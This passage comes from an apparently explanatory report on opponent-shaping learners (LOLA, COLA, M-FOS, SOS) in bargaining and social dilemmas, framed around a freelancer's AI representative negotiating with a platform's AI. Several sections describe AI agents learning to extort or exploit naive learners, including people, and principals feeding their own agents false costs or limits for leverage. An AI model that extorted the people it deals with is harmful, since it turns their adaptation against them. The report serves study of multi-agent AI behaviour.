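Memory has the same effect. Suppose a program considers only the last N rounds, and the platform has demanded 4 in all of them. If the platform switches to demanding 6, the program gives way once more than N/3 of the rounds it remembers contain that demand. That takes two rounds with a memory of five, and 21 with a memory of sixty. A fast naive program would be an easier target than the freelancer herself.

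But learning slowly helps only if it discourages the platform from trying. If the platform goes ahead anyway, the learner with the longest record forgoes 126 units during the conflict, and the one with the shortest forgoes 12. A slow learner also reacts badly to real changes. If the platform's budget has fallen and it will demand 6 from now on, the learner should accept 4 at once, and holding out for 21 rounds wastes 84 units.

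A learning-aware representative can consider what the platform stands to gain, which the counting rule ignores. With a record of eight in ten, a campaign is profitable only if more than nine weeks of the contract remain when it starts. Two demands of 6 in week 5 of a 52-week contract could well be an attempt to shape her. The same two demands in week 46 would come too late for a campaign to be profitable before the contract ended. Unless the platform expects to renew, a real change in its budget is the more likely explanation, and the representative should accept 4.

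Slow learning also protects a player only for a time. A no-regret learner's average payoff catches up in the long run with what its best single move would have earned. Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a player who knows such a learner's payoffs can steer it and average almost the full Stackelberg value, which is 6 in the demand game (as recounted in Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*). The result covers slow no-regret learners as well as fast ones, provided the game is long enough.

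Keeping the principal's limit secret gives better protection. Zhang and colleagues proved that a player who knows the learner is no-regret but doesn't know its payoffs has no method that is sure to reach the Stackelberg value. This is true even if the player has narrowed the learner's payoffs down to two candidates, because for any method, some no-regret learner will defeat it in one of the two cases. So a representative that reveals its principal's limit gives the opponent the information it needs for steering. Secrecy may not last in a game as simple as the freelancer's, though. Zhang and colleagues also describe a method that works against a learner that has two moves and whose payoff rises at every step, because the player can discover the learner's payoffs by watching it adapt.

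### The slower side can lead

Slowness can make shaping harder, and it can also let the slower side lead. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a company's algorithm and the people it makes decisions about, each adapting to the other at its own pace. If one side updates far more often, it will have settled on its best reply before the other side moves again. The slower side only ever experiences that settled reply, so it can choose its behaviour with the reply in mind, which makes it a Stackelberg leader.

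One example comes from ride-hailing. Drivers sometimes log off together, the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, and the drivers come back to work at the higher price. The company has far more computing power than the drivers, but the drivers lead because its algorithm reacts to them almost instantly.

This depends on a large difference in speed. In the simulations by Zrnic and colleagues, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. The slower side must also choose its behaviour based on the reaction it will produce, as the drivers do. A freelancer with a long record who only counts past demands is hard to shape, but she isn't leading, because she is just responding to what the platform has done. A representative that predicts the platform's reply could help her use her slowness to lead.

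Leading isn't always an advantage. In the demand game the leader gets 6 and the follower 4, but in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. It is strictly better in games like matching pennies, where whoever shows a coin first loses. Sometimes the same order suits both sides. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for two standard methods of predicting outcomes from data that people can alter, both the company and the people do at least as well when the people lead as when the company leads.

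### The Red King effect

A version of this advantage arises in evolution without anyone planning it. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modelled how species that benefit from each other come to divide the benefits, and found that the more slowly evolving species tends to get the larger share. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, in which a species in conflict with another, such as a predator with its prey, must evolve quickly just to keep its place. Bergstrom explained the finding in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002): "Species that evolve fast give in more to pressure than species that evolve slowly."

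The freelancer example shows how this happens. Suppose there is a large population of freelancers and another of platforms, and half of each demand 4 while half demand 6. At first, demanding 4 earns 4 and demanding 6 earns 3 on average, so both populations begin to shift towards 4, one faster than the other. Once more than two thirds of the faster population demand 4, demanding 6 becomes the better choice for the slower population, which shifts back towards 6 and ends with the larger share.

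If the two possible demands were 3 and 7, the faster population would get the 7. Against an evenly divided population, demanding 7 earns 3.5 on average and demanding 3 earns 3, so both populations start to shift towards demanding 7. The faster one gets there first, and the slower one then has to settle for 3.

O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found a similar switch in simulations where agents could also demand an equal split of 5. Her agents learn much as the freelancer does, by remembering recent demands and giving the best reply. Members of a minority learn about the majority faster than the majority learns about them, because they meet the other group more often. The slower-learning majority tended to gain when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the minority tended to gain when it was 1 or 2. O'Connor also reports a 1993 proof by the economist Peyton Young that the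 group with the shorter memory ends up with the smaller share, because its members react more readily to the other side's occasional mistakes.

In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) restate Bergstrom and Lachmann's exact condition for which side has the advantage in games with two moves. If one side insists and the other yields, the side that insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both insist, both get 0, and if both yield, both get k. The slower side has the advantage when k > 1, and the faster side has it when k < 1. Having the advantage means that more of the possible starting points lead to that side's preferred outcome.

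The freelancer's game corresponds to k = 1.5. By insisting on 6 instead of yielding, she gains 2 if the platform yields and loses 4 if it insists. At k = 1.5 the gain and loss are 0.5 and 1, which is the same ratio, and in this model only the ratio affects which side has the advantage. So the slower side should do better in her game, at least at first. When Veller and colleagues added rare mutations that can move populations from one outcome to the other, the advantage at k = 1.5 eventually passed to the side under stronger selection, which evolves faster. In their small populations this seems to take at least a thousand generations, so a 52-week contract would probably end before the faster side benefited.

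Other changes to the game can favour the faster side. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that the faster side can win when more than two individuals interact at once. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that adding rewards was enough to switch the result, as were unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), majorities gain when conflict does a lot of damage and minorities gain when it does little. When O'Connor let her agents choose among nine demands instead of three, the faster learners did slightly better than the slower ones.

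That last result reversed again when O'Connor made the agents risk-averse, so that they preferred a small certain amount to a chance of a larger one. The faster learners then moved quickly to low demands and stayed there. High stakes can have a similar effect. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how senior and junior researchers come to agree on author order on their papers. The senior researchers have more to lose if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and settle for less. A freelancer who needs the platform's money for rent is probably cautious and has a lot at stake, and both push her towards giving way early.

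There is also some evidence from people. In *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019), 112 participants bargained repeatedly in groups of unequal size, and members of the minority groups ended up with less. That fits the Red King effect, although the participants bargained with each other and not with an AI.

### Delegation as commitment

In a separate chapter on the Red King effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) explain the slower species' advantage as a form of commitment. Because it can't change its behavior quickly, it can keep up a threat that a faster species would soon abandon. O'Connor compares this to the economist Thomas Schelling's advice for the game of Chicken, which is to throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

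Schelling had applied the same thought to agents in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). An agent can strengthen its principal's position because it has less freedom than the principal. If the other side can see that the agent's instructions are hard to change, it has no reason to press the agent for concessions the agent has no authority to make. An agent can also have its own reasons to stand firm. A motorist's threat to sue over a minor accident isn't very believable, but an insurance company's is, because the company has a reputation to protect in future cases.

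Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai formalized this idea in a general model in *Observable Contracts* (1991). In their model, each principal signs a contract that ties its agent's pay to the outcome, everyone sees the contracts, and then the agents play the game. With suitable contracts, the principals can reach efficient outcomes that would not be stable if they played for themselves.

This works only if the contracts are visible. Suppose the freelancer instructs her representative to demand 6 every week for a year and gives up the power to change the instruction. If the platform can verify this, its best reply is to demand 4. If it can't, then for all the platform knows, she told the representative to accept 4 as soon as the platform resists. The secret instruction then gains her nothing in a single round, and if the platform also demands 6, she loses the 4 she could have had.

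Repeated play offers a partial substitute, because an opponent that learns may not need to read the contract. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse two firms whose learning programs decide how much to produce, in a market where the price is 1 minus total output. Producing a unit costs each firm 1/2, and if both report this truthfully to their own programs, each earns 1/36 a round. Now suppose one firm tells its own program that the cost is only 3/8. The program raises output from 1/6 to 1/4, the rival's program learns to cut back from 1/6 to 1/8, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The rival's program never sees the false figure, only the extra output. (If both firms misreport as far as it pays them to, each ends with 1/50, less than they earned by being truthful.)

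The freelancer's representative could likewise hold out until the platform's AI learned that the representative would not give way. She would lose 4 units in every week in which both sides demanded 6. Visible instructions would let her avoid that loss.

A learning-aware representative doesn't automatically have this kind of strength. If it recalculates its best demand each week, and the platform's AI has learned this, the platform can publicly commit to demanding 6 and the representative will settle for 4. Schelling's agent would not settle for 4, because it has no authority to do so. To get more than 4 from such a platform, the representative must be able to keep demanding 6 even when conceding would get it more, and the platform's AI must learn this before the platform commits.

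## What happens when each side models the other's modelling

To shape the platform's AI, a representative has to predict how that AI will learn. If the platform's AI is also predicting the representative, neither side can finish its prediction first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an endless chain, in which each side has to predict the other's predictions about it.

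LOLA stops this chain after one level by assuming that its opponent is a naive learner. This assumption holds for the freelancer, but when two LOLA players meet, each accounts for a naive update that the other will not make.

### Orders of awareness

An obvious correction is for each player to assume that the other uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues call this second-order LOLA. But if both players use it, each is wrong again, because it assumes the other is a first-order player.

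Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, wrote the whole sequence as one rule. Let h₁ⁿ be the step that player 1 takes at order n, and h₂ⁿ the step that player 2 takes. In terms of payoffs, the first three orders for player 1 are:

- Order 0 (naive learner): h₁⁰ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)
- Order 1 (LOLA): h₁¹ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂⁰)
- Order 2 (second-order LOLA): h₁² = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂¹)

In general, h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ). The gradient includes the way h₂ⁿ changes with θ₁, which is how player 1 shapes player 2's learning. This version keeps the anticipation term that Foerster and colleagues left out. The superscript is the player's order of awareness. A player of order n models its opponent correctly only if the opponent has order n − 1, so two players of the same order are both wrong, however high that order is.

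The demand game shows what each order of modelling changes. Suppose the platform's AI demands 6 in 50% of rounds and the representative does so in 40%, and both learn with a step size of 0.1. A positive gradient means the platform's AI will demand 6 more often.

| Platform's order | Change it expects in the representative's probability of demanding 6 | Platform's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.40 |
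| 1 | −0.10 | +2.00 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.99 |
| 3 | −0.08 | +3.15 |
| 4 | +0.09 | +2.17 |

A first-order platform predicts that the representative will retreat, so it pushes hard. A second-order platform predicts that the representative will push back, so it pushes half as hard. A third-order platform predicts that the representative will foresee the pressure and retreat after all. At higher orders, the gradient continues to zigzag upwards and eventually converges to +5.54, provided the step size is below 0.12.

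Willi and colleagues found the same dependence on step size in a game where each player picks a number. Each player's loss is the square of the sum of the two numbers, minus twice its own number. If both numbers start at zero and the step size is 1, a naive learner raises its number by 2, a first-order player by 6, a second-order player by 14 and a third-order player by 30. With more reasoning, these players' predictions of each other's moves become less accurate.

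Higher orders are also hard to compute. Second-order LOLA needs third derivatives, which Foerster and colleagues say are very noisy when estimated from sampled play. Willi and colleagues proved that the series behind another method, Competitive Gradient Descent, reproduces the higher orders of LookAhead, the learner that anticipates its opponent's step without trying to shape it. Schäfer and Anandkumar, who developed the method, had claimed in 2019 that the series reproduced the higher orders of LOLA, which would have given the end of the sequence in a single formula.

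### Ways to stop the regress

COLA, the method of Willi and colleagues, skips the sequence and looks for two learning rules that are correct about each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the steps that the two players take, the rules are consistent when

f₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for all values of θ₁ and θ₂. COLA represents the two rules as neural networks and trains them to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation. This can succeed where the orders run away. In the number game with a step size of 1, the measured mismatch was 131,072 for sixth-order players and practically zero for COLA.

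The method assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs and parameters, and that the other player uses the matching rule. Willi and colleagues proved that the number game has several consistent pairs of rules, so two companies that train their AIs separately could end up with rules from different pairs. In the experiments, however, separate training runs tended to find similar solutions.

Willi and colleagues also tried COLA on a small ultimatum game, which is closer to the freelancer's problem than the prisoner's dilemma. One player proposes to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2, and the other can reject the 8–2 split and leave both with nothing. When the players assumed that their opponent learned in large steps, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the even split. When they assumed small steps, every method ended at 8–2. The assumed step size also mattered in the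 repeated prisoner's dilemma, where COLA defected with small steps and earned close to the full cooperative payoff with large ones. So a player's assumption about how fast the other learns can determine how they divide the money, even when their learning rules are meant to agree.

Modelling the opponent correctly did not make the players less pushy. Earlier work had called LOLA players "arrogant" because each acts as if it could shape the other without adapting in turn, and had suggested that their false assumption about the opponent was the cause. One symptom is that LOLA players leave stable outcomes, meaning those to which naive learners would return after a small disturbance. Willi and colleagues proved that players with consistent rules can leave them too.

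M-FOS learns by trial and error in its outer game and assumes nothing about how the opponent learns, so two M-FOS players can train against each other without recursion. But it needs an opponent to practise on. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that this means repeatedly resetting the opponent to its starting state, which is unrealistic when the two sides' interests conflict. The platform is unlikely to lend out its AI for this, so a representative would have to practise on a stand-in.

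A version of the original problem also returns in the outer game, because two M-FOS players that train together are independent learners one level up. Lu and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on where the players start, so they trained them against only naive opponents at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS players. With this schedule, two M-FOS players averaged −1.01 each in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gives −1, and most of their final strategies resembled tit-for-tat.

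A small amount of randomness can end the regress if programs can read and run each other's code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, which has probability ε at each layer. If ε is 0.05, the chain ends after 20 layers on average. The last layer always cooperates, and every layer above copies that.

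A program that always defects does worse against this program than one that cooperates. With Hutter's payoffs, the defector would get 40 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise, an average of 11.5, while a cooperator gets 30. An older design by Moshe Tennenholtz cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference in code led to defection. Oesterheld's program responds to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the program also cooperates with programs that look for a mathematical proof that their opponent will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that the approach doesn't generally work with three or more players and reaches only some of the possible equilibria with two, and proposes a more general version.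 The approach requires a platform that lets the representative run its opponent's code.

There is also an ideal solution, in which each agent predicts its own future actions along with everyone else's. In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, an agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of a world that contains both players, and updates them as the game goes on. If the true description is among the candidates, the agents' predictions of each other become consistent at every depth. Meulemans and colleagues proved that certain idealised agents, which consider every world a computer could simulate, meet this condition. A practical system can consider far fewer candidates, and it can predict badly if none of them contains a player like its opponent.

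### What one more order is worth

If each extra order of awareness earned more, the representative's owner would have to keep paying for the next one. Foerster and colleagues tested whether a higher order earned more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found no gain. Later tests of M-FOS against LOLA, with the same payoffs, gave conflicting results.

| First player against second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
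|---|---|---|
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA against LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS (PPO) against LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |

A second-order player models a LOLA opponent exactly right, yet both players did worse than two LOLA players would have. Second-order LOLA also did worse than ordinary LOLA against a naive learner, scoring −1.46 rather than −1.28. Foerster and colleagues concluded that a pair of LOLA players might be stable among gradient-based learning rules. They left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

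Lu and colleagues found such an adversary by training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful of many randomly altered copies. Against this version, LOLA scored below the −2 it could have got by always defecting. When they trained M-FOS with PPO, a standard method that improves a single copy step by step, it only drew with LOLA. Zhou and colleagues also found a draw in a separate tournament, at −1.02 each.

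So LOLA is exploitable, but a shaper may fail to find out how to exploit it. The successful version won because it had a long horizon (100 episodes instead of one learning step) and a search method that happened to find the weakness, not because it added an order of awareness. For a freelancer comparing representatives, how far ahead each one plans may matter more than how many layers of modelling it contains.

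In the same tables, Lu and colleagues reported M-FOS's self-play score of −1.01 only for the PPO version. They gave no such score for the version that exploited LOLA, so it is unknown whether that more dangerous version would cooperate with a copy of itself.

### How two extorters come to cooperate

Oddly, players who learn to exploit others can end up cooperating with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traced how this happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Learning-aware agents that trained against naive learners became extorters, even if they had started out always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

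When two extorters meet, each is also extorted by the other and can raise its own payoff by cooperating a little more. As both do so, the unequal terms disappear.

Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other only when the group included naive learners from the start. In a group of learning-aware agents alone, they never escaped mutual defection, because no agent saw another one learn. An agent that always defects needs some evidence that a different strategy could change the other side's behaviour, and it gets this by watching a naive learner respond.

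This also explains why LOLA players cooperate, and why looking further ahead can make things worse. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy. After a few simulated learning steps, this imagined opponent still behaves much like the real one, which is another shaper, so LOLA has an incentive to cooperate with it. After 20 steps, the imagined opponent has become an ordinary naive learner, and LOLA has an incentive only to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues found that two players looking this far ahead tried to extort each other and both scored poorly, although the same strategy did extort a real naive learner. The platform's three-round campaign against the freelancer needs foresight over several learning steps, so a platform that has trained its AI to exploit people may have prepared it badly for bargaining with her representative.

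The outcome also depends on the training method. Meulemans and colleagues repeated the mixed-group experiment with neural networks that had memory across many episodes and no information about what kind of opponent they faced. Learning-aware agents trained with COALA-PG, the team's own rule, extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group ended up defecting, because that rule gives too much weight to the current episode and too little to later ones. The M-FOS self-play score came from a simpler setting, in which a strategy was five numbers and the program could calculate payoffs exactly, so a developer who used M-FOS in a larger system could not count on the same result.

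Weis and colleagues showed in February 2026 that cooperation can emerge without a separate class of naive learners. Their agents adapt within each 100-round game, while training changes their parameters more slowly. Others can therefore extort an agent as it adapts during a game, and the agent can discover how to extort others over the course of training. In training, each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was a set of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it had.

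The experiments used two training methods. A2C is ordinary trial-and-error learning. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains an agent to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, and then shifts it towards moves with better predicted results. PPI is a practical approximation of the ideal agents that predict themselves. Over ten runs, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

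Weis and colleagues then tested the steps of this process separately. Training only against the random strategies was enough to make an agent extortable. Next, they took two PPI agents that had learned to extort such an agent and trained them against each other. The two pushed each other towards cooperation within each game, and the changes in their parameters then made that cooperation permanent. The A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some could fall back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting conditions.

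Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In the first, the agents played only against another learning agent and never met the random strategies, so they had no reason to learn how to adapt within a game. In the second, the agents still met both kinds of opponent, but the researchers told them at the start which kind they faced and, if it was a fixed strategy, what its five probabilities were. These agents didn't need to work out their opponent during play, so they never became extortable.

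The second change points to a risk for the freelancer, because the platform will usually know whether it is dealing with a person or with her representative. It could train one AI to deal with people, who are worth extorting, and another to deal with representatives. Cooperation in the experiment depended on agents being exploitable themselves and having to treat every opponent as possibly exploitable. A representative that nobody could influence would also give the platform's AI no reason to try cooperating.

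These agents were small networks, but Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, because those models adapt to recent input and train on varied material. Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments with language models can't confirm this, because the researchers paired their shaper with naive learners, not with another shaper.

### Agreement on what counts as cooperation

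The cooperative results come almost entirely from prisoner's dilemmas, where both players agree on what cooperation is. Each extorter wants the other to cooperate more, so if both succeed, the result is mutual cooperation, which is the best symmetric outcome.

In the demand game, each side wants the other to demand 4. If both succeed, the freelancer gets only the 4 she could have secured alone. The fair result, an average of 5 each, requires the two AIs to make different demands in a given week and then swap, and mutual extortion doesn't push them towards that.

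In some experiments, the players did have to settle who got more. Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in a game where two players gather apples that grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Agents that had trained with both naive and learning-aware partners divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by other methods. This is encouraging, but the two players had the same abilities and payoffs, so an equal division was the obvious one. Willi and colleagues tested Chicken with large assumed learning steps. COLA players swerved, and LOLA players also swerved if they calculated the effect of the other's step exactly, but crashed if they used the usual approximation.

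Even perfect mutual prediction would not solve the problem of division. Two identical AIs in a prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate. But if they play one round of the demand game, and each demands 6 with probability p knowing that the other uses the same p, each averages 4 + 2p − 6p², which is never more than 4.17. Over many weeks they could do better by waiting until their demands differed and then taking turns demanding 6. But the AI that got 6 in the first week their demands differed would earn more by demanding 6 again, if it expected the other to accept 4.

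## Which representative each principal would choose, and whether this escalates

Once the freelancer has delegated the weekly demand, she only has to decide which representative to use and how to set it up. The platform makes the same decision about its own AI. These two decisions form a separate game, the principals' game, in which each principal chooses an agent and its settings, and the payoff is what that agent then obtains.

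Suppose two agents are on offer, a weak shaper W and a strong shaper S. Write U(S, W) for what a principal gets by sending S against W. The choice between them is an arms race if three conditions hold:

1. U(S, W) > U(W, W), so the strong shaper pays against a weak one.
2. U(S, S) > U(W, S), so it also pays against another strong one.
3. U(S, S) < U(W, W), so both principals end up worse off than if both had kept the weak one.

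This makes the principals' choice of representative a prisoner's dilemma, in which choosing the strong shaper is defection. If the second condition fails, the principals are playing Chicken. Each wants to be the only one with a strong shaper, and both may rush to commit first. If the third fails, both can upgrade without ending up worse off, before counting the price of the agents. Once that price is included, both principals may pay for an upgrade that benefits neither, even if two strong shapers earn as much as two weak ones.

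### A menu of shapers

Hutter let two principals choose from a menu of learning programs and measured what each pairing earned. The menu included LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a method from Letcher and colleagues. SOS uses the same terms as LOLA but scales down the shaping term whenever that term would reverse the step a learner would take using anticipation alone. It also fades out shaping where a naive learner would stop, so it stops there too.

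Gentleness is a disadvantage in bargaining. In an ultimatum game where the proposer can offer either an even split of $10 or an 8–2 split in their own favour, an SOS responder only ever becomes more willing to accept the $2, because at any given moment $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder that looks far enough ahead sometimes becomes less willing, because the risk of rejection pushes the proposer towards the even split.

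The number game in which higher-order players overshot also comes from Letcher and colleagues, who call it the tandem game. Each player gains from a larger number of its own, but both lose as the sum moves away from zero. If the numbers are x and y, two SOS players stop where x + y = 1, and their payoffs then add up to 0. Two LOLA players stop where

x + y = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)²

Here η is the size of the opponent's learning step that each player anticipates. With η = 0.1, the sum is 1.31 and the payoffs total −0.82. As η approaches 0.5, the sum and the losses grow without limit.

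Against an SOS player, though, a LOLA player does well. It raises its number, the SOS player lowers its own to bring the sum back down, and the LOLA player raises its number again. In Hutter's simulations, a player earned more with LOLA than with SOS against either opponent, yet two SOS players earned more than two LOLA players. All three conditions hold, so this is an arms race. Letcher and colleagues designed SOS to prevent the overshooting, but it helps only if both principals choose it.

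The prisoner's dilemma did not produce a race to look further ahead. The agents in this test play a single round, but each can predict the other's move before choosing its own, much as Oesterheld's program does. Principals choose η, which sets how far ahead an agent looks in its opponent's learning. It is close to 0 for a naive learner, and at η = 3 an agent looks about three of its opponent's actual learning steps ahead. When an agent with η = 3 met one with η = 1, it earned no more than its opponent on average, and both kept cooperating through 1,000 learning steps. Among the settings Hutter tried, 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent. Two agents with η = 3 earned nearly 30 each, while two naive learners defect and get 10 each, so both principals gain by upgrading.

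Learning-awareness also sustained cooperation. When two naive learners started close to a reciprocating strategy, their cooperation decayed after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that almost always reciprocates, a naive learner does slightly better by cooperating without checking what the opponent will do. Once the learner stops checking, its opponent can profit by defecting.

In Chicken, by contrast, an agent with η = 3 led an agent with η = 1 to swerve almost every time and earned close to the maximum of 40. An η of 3 also beat higher values, so a principal does best with 3 whatever the other principal chooses. But two agents with η = 3 averaged about 20 each, the same as two naive learners.

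This is a borderline case. Each principal loses out if only the other has a shaper, but once both have one, they are back where they started, minus the cost of the agents. Both also get well below the 30 each they would get if both swerved. At some intermediate settings, two identical LOLA players most often both swerved, so principals who could agree on a setting might do better. Two SOS players always stayed close to the naive pattern, in which one swerves and the other goes straight.

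The freelancer's game is repeated, which may help her. When Hutter's agents played Chicken repeatedly, reacting to past moves instead of predictions, both swerved more often over a wide range of settings. That comparison covered only agents with equal settings, so it doesn't show which settings principals would choose for a repeated game.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt

LOLA predicts how its opponent will change by extrapolating from the opponent's current direction of learning. The further ahead it extrapolates, the less reliable the prediction becomes.

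Suppose both AIs in the demand game demand 6 in 90% of rounds, so most rounds end with nothing for either side. The naive gradient is −3.4 for each AI, so both should back down. Anticipation and shaping change the gradient to −3.4 + 52.8η. At η = 0.01 this is −2.9, and both AIs still back down. At η = 0.1 it is +1.9, and both demand 6 even more often, because each predicts that the other is about to back down. At η = 1, the other side's predicted probability of demanding 6 falls from 0.9 to −2.5, which is impossible.

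Hutter's agents crashed similarly. With a high η and the usual linear approximation, two LOLA players both went straight and got −30 each. So did two SOS players, although SOS was meant to rule out this behaviour. Its safeguard compares the shaping term with the step an anticipating learner would take, but at high η that learner also goes straight because it expects the opponent to swerve. The exact calculation, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, gave very different outcomes.

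A race to look further ahead therefore has a limit, at least among agents like LOLA. But that limit comes from how LOLA makes its predictions. M-FOS planned over 100 episodes, and its best version exploited LOLA, so principals might switch from competing over settings to competing over methods.

### What principals tell their own agents

A principal can choose what to tell her agent even if she can't change how it learns. Kolumbus and Nisan studied users who enter figures, such as costs, into learning agents that play for them. The agents are no-regret learners and don't try to influence each other, so any shaping comes from the users.

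Their example of two firms, in which one gained by telling its program that its costs were lower than they were, becomes an arms race when both firms can do it. Each unit really costs 1/2 to produce. If each firm can report either the true cost or 2/5, these are the profits in thousandths:

| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reports 1/2** | 27.8, 27.8 | 17.8, 31.1 |
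| **Firm 1 reports 2/5** | 31.1, 17.8 | 20.0, 20.0 |

A firm gains by reporting 2/5, whatever the other firm does, but when both do it, each earns 28% less than if both had been truthful. Against a truthful rival, the most profitable false report is 3/8, as in the earlier example. That report leaves the rival earning only 1/64.

This race soon ends with both firms reporting a cost of 0.4. If the rival reports a cost of x, a firm's best report is (2 − x)/4. If both firms start by reporting truthfully, the first then lowers its report to 0.375, the second answers with 0.406, the first moves to 0.398, and so on toward 0.4. Each firm's best false report is closer to the truth when the other firm is also misreporting. Customers benefit, since the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

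A firm's own program would never find this strategy. A no-regret program compares its earnings with what another fixed output would have earned against the rival's actual output. If the rival produces 1/6, raising output from 1/6 to 1/4 cuts profit from 1/36 to 1/48, so the comparison favors staying at 1/6. But the user knows that the rival's program is also learning and will respond by cutting its output, and that cut makes the false report profitable.

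One firm can also win such a race. If its costs are far enough below the other's, it can report a cost so low that the rival's program learns to produce nothing. The lower-cost firm then earns at least as much as it would have if both had reported truthfully.

In other games, misreporting helps both users. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, the first user's agent chooses Up or Down and the second user's agent chooses Left or Right. The first user's payoffs are:

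| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 3 |
| **Down** | 2 | 4 |

Down always gives the first user 1 more than Up, so a truthfully informed agent learns to play Down. The second user's agent then learns to play Left, and the first user gets 2. If the first agent played Up, the second would learn to play Right, and the first user would get 3. The first user can move play toward Up and Right by telling the agent that Up against Left is worth far more than its true value of 1. The larger the exaggeration, the closer the first user's average comes to 3.5. The second user then gains by exaggerating too, and the first user ends up with about 3 and the second with about 4. Both do better than if they had reported truthfully.

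In games like matching pennies, a user gains by being the only one to misreport, but when both have settled on their best reports, each earns exactly what they would have earned by reporting truthfully. The incentive to misreport also depends on the market's rules. In separate work on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users gain by misreporting to their agents when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not when the winner pays its own bid.

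Their theorems don't cover the demand game, which has several equilibria, but a simple example shows what misreporting could do there. Suppose the freelancer falsely tells her representative that she would lose money if paid 4. The representative then demands 6 every week, and a learning AI on the other side settles on 4. The platform can mislead its AI in the same way. If neither misreports, two naive learners settle on one of the two fixed-demand equilibria, and each side averages 5 if the two are equally likely.

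| | Platform truthful | Platform misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **Freelancer truthful** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Freelancer misreports** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which misreporting is a principal's best choice only if the other principal is truthful. Delegation has moved the conflict from the weekly demands to the instructions without changing its structure.

### Separately trained ideas of fairness

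Principals who don't try to gain an advantage can still choose agents that fail to coordinate with each other. Stastny and colleagues trained agents in separate runs, as two companies would, and then paired agents from different runs. LOLA players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but they often failed to coordinate in a repeated game where both players must choose the same concert (payoffs of 4 and 1 for Bach, 2 each for Stravinsky). Players that had trained together agreed on a concert, but different runs settled on different concerts.

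The researchers also tested agents with an explicit standard of fairness, defined as a chosen measure of joint welfare. Each agent learns to maximise its standard and punishes an opponent that departs from it. One standard was the total payoff, and the other was the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. The agents played a coin-collecting game in which full cooperation favours one player. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

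| | Player 2: total payoff | Player 2: equality | Player 2: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

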